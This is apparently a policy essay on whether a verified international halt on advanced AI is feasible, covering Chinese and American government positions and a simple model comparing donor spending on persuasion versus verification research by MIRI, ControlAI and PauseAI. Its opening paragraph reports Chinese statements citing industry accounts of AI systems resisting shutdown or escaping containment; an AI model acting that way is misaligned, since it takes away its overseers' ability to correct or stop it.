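China's government talks about the dangers of AI more openly than many Americans assume. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), last updated in October, collects public statements by Chinese leaders and scientists. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control" and called for a global framework based on consensus. In September, China's main AI standards body wrote that AI was showing signs of improving itself, and described industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown or escaped containment.

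These statements are good evidence that the extinction argument, or something close to it, has reached people near the top of the Chinese system. They are weak evidence about verification, since none of the officials MIRI quotes offers to admit foreign inspectors. Xi did mention "technological monitoring", but in a list that also included laws, early warning and emergency response, most of which a government can handle on its own. MIRI also chose the statements because they were encouraging.

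Chatham House is much more pessimistic. It writes that China "cannot accept" verification that gives outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also sees no incentive for the United States to limit its companies through an international agreement when Washington could regulate them at home. It considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present.

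The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Chatham House is describing only one kind of access. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras or confirm that a data center is switched off without seeing anyone's model. China already admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to some civil nuclear sites, so it does not refuse foreign inspectors on principle. But MIRI's draft agreement would require developers of medium-sized models to hand over all their code and data. If Chatham House is right, China would probably reject that requirement. Negotiators would therefore benefit more from methods that check declared work without revealing it than from methods that are only harder to fool.

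Secrecy is only part of China's objection. When Dario Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, he also urged Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was one of the Chinese scholars who criticized the essay in the state-owned *Global Times*, and she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. She is apparently the same Xiao Qian whom MIRI's memo quotes in favor of trust and cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and described AI as a core part of its sovereignty, according to The News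 International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

That same month, China's minister of state security published an essay on six major risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government that fears AI could threaten its rule may want tighter control over its own companies but not limits that a foreign power can inspect.

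Chinese engineers would have more reason to trust a verification system they had helped design. Scher and Thiergart note that each side would worry that the other had built hidden weaknesses into the equipment. Daley suggests starting with parallel national tests or unofficial joint exercises before governments harden their positions, and working in much shorter cycles than the two decades the seismologists took. Joint work would not remove the suspicion that a slowdown benefits the country in the lead, especially if the United States tightened its chip controls at the same time.

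The American obstacle is different. Bessent has said that the country's AI companies must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government that thinks this way resembles the government in the earlier example, which prefers racing to a mutual halt, and better inspections would do little to change its mind. Daley similarly expects that a country that is behind may welcome monitoring that warns of its rival's progress, while a leading country that hopes for a lasting advantage has no reason to provide it. For now, verification research addresses China's objections better than America's, and persuasion matters most in Washington.

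The two governments' agreements so far avoid the problem because neither side has to let the other inspect anything to make them. In September they set up regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise would be among the hardest to check, given the Oxford report's findings on AI in weapons.

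These deals show that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing over it. They are much weaker evidence about a halt, because under these deals each government loses little if the other breaks its word. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. If so, even sudden political will could be wasted for lack of staff, which is another reason to prepare early.

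Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed to exchange the locations of their countries' largest AI data centers, as Barnett suggests, each country could check the other's list against satellite images without on-site inspections.

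## What does a group's spending reveal about the constraint it believes binds?

MIRI pays researchers to work on verification, while ControlAI and PauseAI spend almost everything on persuasion. A group deciding how to spend its next million dollars has to ask what the money would change, which depends on more than which obstacle is bigger. The groups could therefore spend differently even if they agreed about what is preventing a halt, though disagreement is the simplest explanation.

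### A simple model of the choice

Let W be the chance that governments come to want a halt enough to accept its drawbacks, and V the chance that, if they do, they can verify it well enough for it to work. The chance of a halt is W × V. Nobody knows either number, so the values below are illustrative.

Suppose W is 0.05 and V is 0.6, so the chance of a halt, W × V, is 0.03. If $1M of persuasion raises W by 0.01, the chance becomes 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036, a gain of 0.006. If $1M of verification research raises V by 0.05, the chance becomes 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325, a gain of 0.0025. Persuasion raises the chance more, even though it adds fewer points, because it increases W by a fifth, while the research increases V by only a twelfth, and the product grows in the same proportion as the factor that changes.

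Funding verification is the better choice only if $1M raises V by more than 0.12, which is also an increase of a fifth. That would be a huge effect in a mature field, but it is possible in a small and neglected one. MIRI's Technical Governance Team is tiny, and some prototypes would be cheap to build. If nobody else would have paid for this work, the first million could achieve far more than the fiftieth. A group can therefore think political will is much scarcer than good verification and still rationally fund verification.

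If every doubling of spending on persuasion raises W by some percentage, and every doubling of spending on verification raises V by the same percentage, the field as a whole should spend equally on both, whether W is 0.05 or 0.5. A single group should fund whichever of the two the others have funded less, so its budget may mostly reflect what it thinks they are neglecting.

Different assumptions change the answer:

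| Assumption | Gain from $1M of persuasion | Gain from $1M of verification research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.006 | 0.0025 |
| Verification is neglected, so $1M raises V by 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| W has already grown to 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| Only the weaker factor counts | 0.01 | 0 |
| Verification research also raises W by 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0064 |

If only the weaker factor counts, the chance of a halt is W, and verification research doesn't help until W passes 0.6. This assumption, which people who call political will "the bottleneck" sometimes make, is too strict for a halt, because governments ready to sign could still lack a good way to check on each other. In the starting case, this happens 40 percent of the time.

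The last row covers governments that commit more readily to what they can check. Verification research then produces the larger gain if it raises W by about 0.0054, a little more than half of persuasion's direct effect on W. Persuasion can also help verification, since governments that badly want a halt may give inspectors wider access. If the persuasion money also raised V by 0.02, its gain would grow from 0.006 to 0.0072.

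Verification research also becomes more valuable as political will grows. With the effects in the starting case, it becomes more valuable than persuasion once W passes 0.12. Whether W is near that point depends on which politicians one counts. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. But a halt needs politicians who push for safety even at some personal sacrifice, and the same essay counts only about three of those.

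### The published case for advocacy

Several donors and researchers have argued that the field should move money from research to advocacy. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe, who directed the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio is backwards. Green-Lowe thinks the central problem is that AI companies profit from taking risks with other people's safety, and that more research will not change this. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses a more exact version of the count, about 203 full-time researchers to 56 advocates, and recommends equal numbers or perhaps three advocates per researcher. Its author runs a think tank that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

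Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a 2025 review for the research organization Rethink Priorities, also prefers advocacy to policy research. Dickens, who is a donor as well, gives these reasons:

- Policy research already receives much more money.
- Somebody has to turn the findings into bills and get them passed.
- People already have some idea of how to regulate AI, so further research probably brings diminishing returns.
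- Research pays off slowly. Ideally the field would spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus before advocating for it, but by then it would probably be too late.

These are good reasons to hire more advocates, but they apply less to verification. The staff counts cover AI governance as a whole, so the field could have too many researchers overall and too few who work on verification. Green-Lowe also has different policies in mind, such as requiring developers to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they release billion-dollar models. A government can enforce such a rule at home with its own courts, so policymakers could know enough to regulate American companies without knowing enough to check on China.

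Dickens sees some value in this kind of research, and the 2025 review calls for work on the infrastructure needed to enforce a pause. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens still favors advocacy but likes MIRI's approach to policy research better than any other organization's. Dickens thinks most policy groups look for something new to publish, while MIRI asks which policies would prevent extinction and what has to happen before governments can adopt them.

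Short timelines weaken the case for some verification research. Suppose a three-year project would raise V by 0.15, enough to make it a better choice than persuasion in the model, but there is a 50 percent chance that governments will decide before it is finished. The expected rise in V is then 0.075, and persuasion is again the better choice. The risk of finishing too late weakens the case for new chip designs more than for inspections or the recording device, which could be ready much sooner. It also weakens the case for slow forms of persuasion, such as building a mass movement.

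One objection to the advocates is that political will may rise on its own as AI becomes more alarming, which would leave verification as the bottleneck. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that this probably won't happen fast enough, and that basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. On this view, W is low and likely to stay low without help, while V is already fairly high. MIRI's researchers were similarly optimistic about V in 2025, but Harack and colleagues at Oxford were less so. A reader who agrees with the Oxford group would set V lower, which makes each point added to it a larger percentage gain.

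The essay adds that AI will speed up research but not the human work of building consensus, so the shortage of advocates should get worse. AI could speed up work on software such as the program that imitates the arithmetic of Nvidia's chips. It would help less with tamper-resistant cases, which people have to manufacture, install and try to break into, or with persuading two governments to trust the results.

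### How much does persuasion buy?

The case for persuasion also depends on how much $1M raises W, and its supporters disagree about this. Miotti and colleagues say a single honest conversation is often enough to bring a politician on board. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* concludes that "single conversations cannot be the plan". It cites research by Broockman and Kalla on ten-minute doorstep conversations, which it describes as the best method of persuasion known. Those conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed".

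Broockman and Kalla measured what people believed, whereas ControlAI counts the lawmakers who sign its statement. The essay's view is probably closer to the truth for a halt, because officials would have to keep supporting it after hearing from the companies and the military. Persuading a government therefore takes many conversations with independent sources, which makes each increase in W more expensive. Industry also meets with officials more often. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

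Persuasion might even lower W. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* discusses Richard Ngo's warning that when advocates raise the alarm without concrete proposals, people may respond by racing or by founding new AI companies. Suppose $1M of persuasion has a 30 percent chance of lowering W by 0.01 and a 70 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain in the chance of a halt falls to 0.0024, just below the gain from verification research in the starting case. Someone who takes this risk seriously could therefore prefer verification research even if they believe political will is scarcer.

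Dickens found in a review of protests that peaceful ones increased public support, and infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, but admits to having no direct evidence for this. Those findings are about whether the public turns against a cause, while Ngo warns about listeners who accept that AI is powerful and draw the wrong conclusion. Dickens agrees that this has happened before and wants advocates to stress AI's danger rather than its importance.

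### Law, donors and prices

A group's legal form affects its budget, whatever the group believes. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so American donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but MIRI may do only limited lobbying. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization. Its donors get no deduction, but according to the IRS, such a group may lobby as its sole or primary activity.

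The limit on lobbying by charities still leaves room for a lot of public persuasion. Under a test that charities can choose, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, one that spends $8M a year, as MIRI planned to in 2026, could spend about $550,000 of it on lobbying. At most a quarter of that could go to grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). But under this test, according to Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021), lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation, and a message to the public counts only if it also calls for action. A charity can therefore spend millions telling people that superintelligence would kill them. The law helps explain why MIRI leaves campaigns for particular bills to others, but not why it spends so much on research.

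Tax rules have a larger effect on donors. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, an essay from 2026, considers a donor with a $5M income who gives $1M to a charity. The first $25,000 is not deductible, and the rest saves the donor 35 percent, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, which is all they could give to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. For this donor, a dollar given to ControlAI has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar given to MIRI.

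Some donors cannot shift their money from research to lobbying. Most private foundations and many workplace matching programs give little or nothing to 501(c)(4) groups. Dickens keeps most of the money set aside for giving in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that cannot support political groups, and so budgets deductible and political gifts separately. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* concludes that individuals should pay for the lobbying that institutions won't fund. It notes that the 501(c)(4) with the largest lobbying budget in AI safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while two nonprofits that conduct safety research or train researchers received more than $30M and nearly $40M.

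Dickens replied that the line between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, since MIRI and PauseAI US are charities that do advocacy. The essay's author agreed. Neither of the two large grants was specifically for verification research, so they don't show that such research is well funded. Still, the tax rules encourage specialization. Charities can fund research with tax-deductible donations, so a 501(c)(4) has good reason to save its own money for lobbying, even if it thinks verification matters just as much.

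People are harder to move between tasks than money. A commenter on Green-Lowe's essay pointed out that few people are good at both AI research and promoting AI governance. An engineer who could design a monitoring device may be a poor lobbyist, so an organization that already employs engineers should keep them on verification even if a new hire would do more good in communications. Existing staff's skills explain a budget for only a year or two, though, because an organization can part with staff, as MIRI did with its theorists in 2024.

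Prices also distort any comparison in dollars. The advertising in ControlAI's $50M plan would cost more than seven times MIRI's projected annual pay for research. A campaign can spend that much because advertising space is expensive and always for sale, but enough qualified researchers would be hard to find in a small field. Higher spending on advertising therefore doesn't show that a group considers research less important.

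### Research that persuades

The two kinds of work overlap. A draft treaty can show a skeptical minister that a halt is possible, which raises W even if governments never adopt any of it. Miotti and colleagues use their policy proposals as a "proof-of-concept" for lawmakers and expect negotiators to change them. Drafts also reduce the danger that Ngo describes, because they give alarmed officials an alternative to racing.

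In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it wanted to turn its governance research into "shovel-ready packages" for concerned politicians. It planned to work out which steps governments could take today at different levels of political will, and which laws they could pass next if they wanted to monitor chips. MIRI would probably record most of this work as research in its accounts, though the work is meant to make the most of existing political will and perhaps to create more.

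MIRI's 2026 projection shows nearly equal pay for research and outreach, but the split would be lopsided if even a modest share of the research pay went to persuasion. The true share is unknown. If a third went to drafts, briefings and legislative advice, about $2.7M would go to persuasion and $1.4M to other research, nearly two to one.

### What each budget shows

PauseAI's budget reveals almost nothing about its view of verification. Its leaders consider a technical framework necessary for a pause, but the group spends nothing on one. A single well-paid technical researcher could use up all its money, and most of its volunteers cannot test chips.

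PauseAI's choice among kinds of persuasion is more informative. It could have briefed lawmakers as ControlAI did, which also costs little on a small scale, but it built local groups. This fits its claim that politicians who understand the danger still need pressure from voters, but it also fits a desire to fill a gap. In an early comment on the funding site Manifund, Dickens called PauseAI "the only game in town" for public advocacy and thought it was a good bet, though it was too early to tell whether it was doing a good job. A donor with that view could support PauseAI without thinking that voters matter more than officials.

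ControlAI's budget is better evidence because its leaders have published what they would do with far more money. With $50M a year, it could easily afford a few engineers to work on verification, but the plan includes none. This suggests that ControlAI doesn't think verification is the best use of its own additional funding, which matches its view that awareness is the bottleneck.

ControlAI may be leaving verification technology to governments or other groups, so it does not follow that it thinks verification is nearly solved. With $500M a year, Miotti and colleagues would like to fund organizations with different approaches, including ones that "directly tackle the need for strong international coordination". That could include verification research, though they do not mention it.

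ControlAI's estimates suggest that such research could be good value for money. If the chance of a ban would otherwise be close to zero, its leaders' 10 percent estimate implies that each million dollars in the plan raises that chance by an average of 0.2 of a percentage point. Assuming again that ControlAI has an 80 percent chance of clearing each of its first five barriers, a million dollars of verification research would match that average if it raised the chance of clearing the last barrier, participation by the major powers, by about 0.6 of a percentage point. That is a modest requirement for such a small field, though better monitoring would do little about a government that wants to win the race.

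ControlAI's statements about awareness are also weaker confirmation than they look, because the $50M plan is an appeal to major donors. Telling those donors that verification was the bottleneck would invite them to give to someone else. MIRI's fundraiser has the same problem, since MIRI asked for money for both communications and governance and described both as necessary. A group's stated diagnosis may match its budget because it believes the diagnosis, or because it recommends the work it already does.

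MIRI pays nearly equal amounts for research and outreach, but this does not show that it considers verification and political will equally serious obstacles. Its pessimism about winning over governments implies a very low W. Even if MIRI thinks the lack of political will is by far the larger obstacle, it could still fund verification research because few others study how to verify a long halt, because some of the tools take years to build, or because its drafts help to persuade officials.

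MIRI's leaders may not have made such a careful comparison. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone who appears to work there wrote that MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. A budget set this way would not reliably show how its leaders rank the obstacles. The fall in MIRI's research spending since 2023 is also easy to misread, because most of what it cut was alignment research.

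MIRI's recent hiring is better evidence than its pay totals, because it shows that its leaders chose to expand persuasion first when money was tight. MIRI advertised its new communications jobs in December 2025, before it received the two large gifts and while it still expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.
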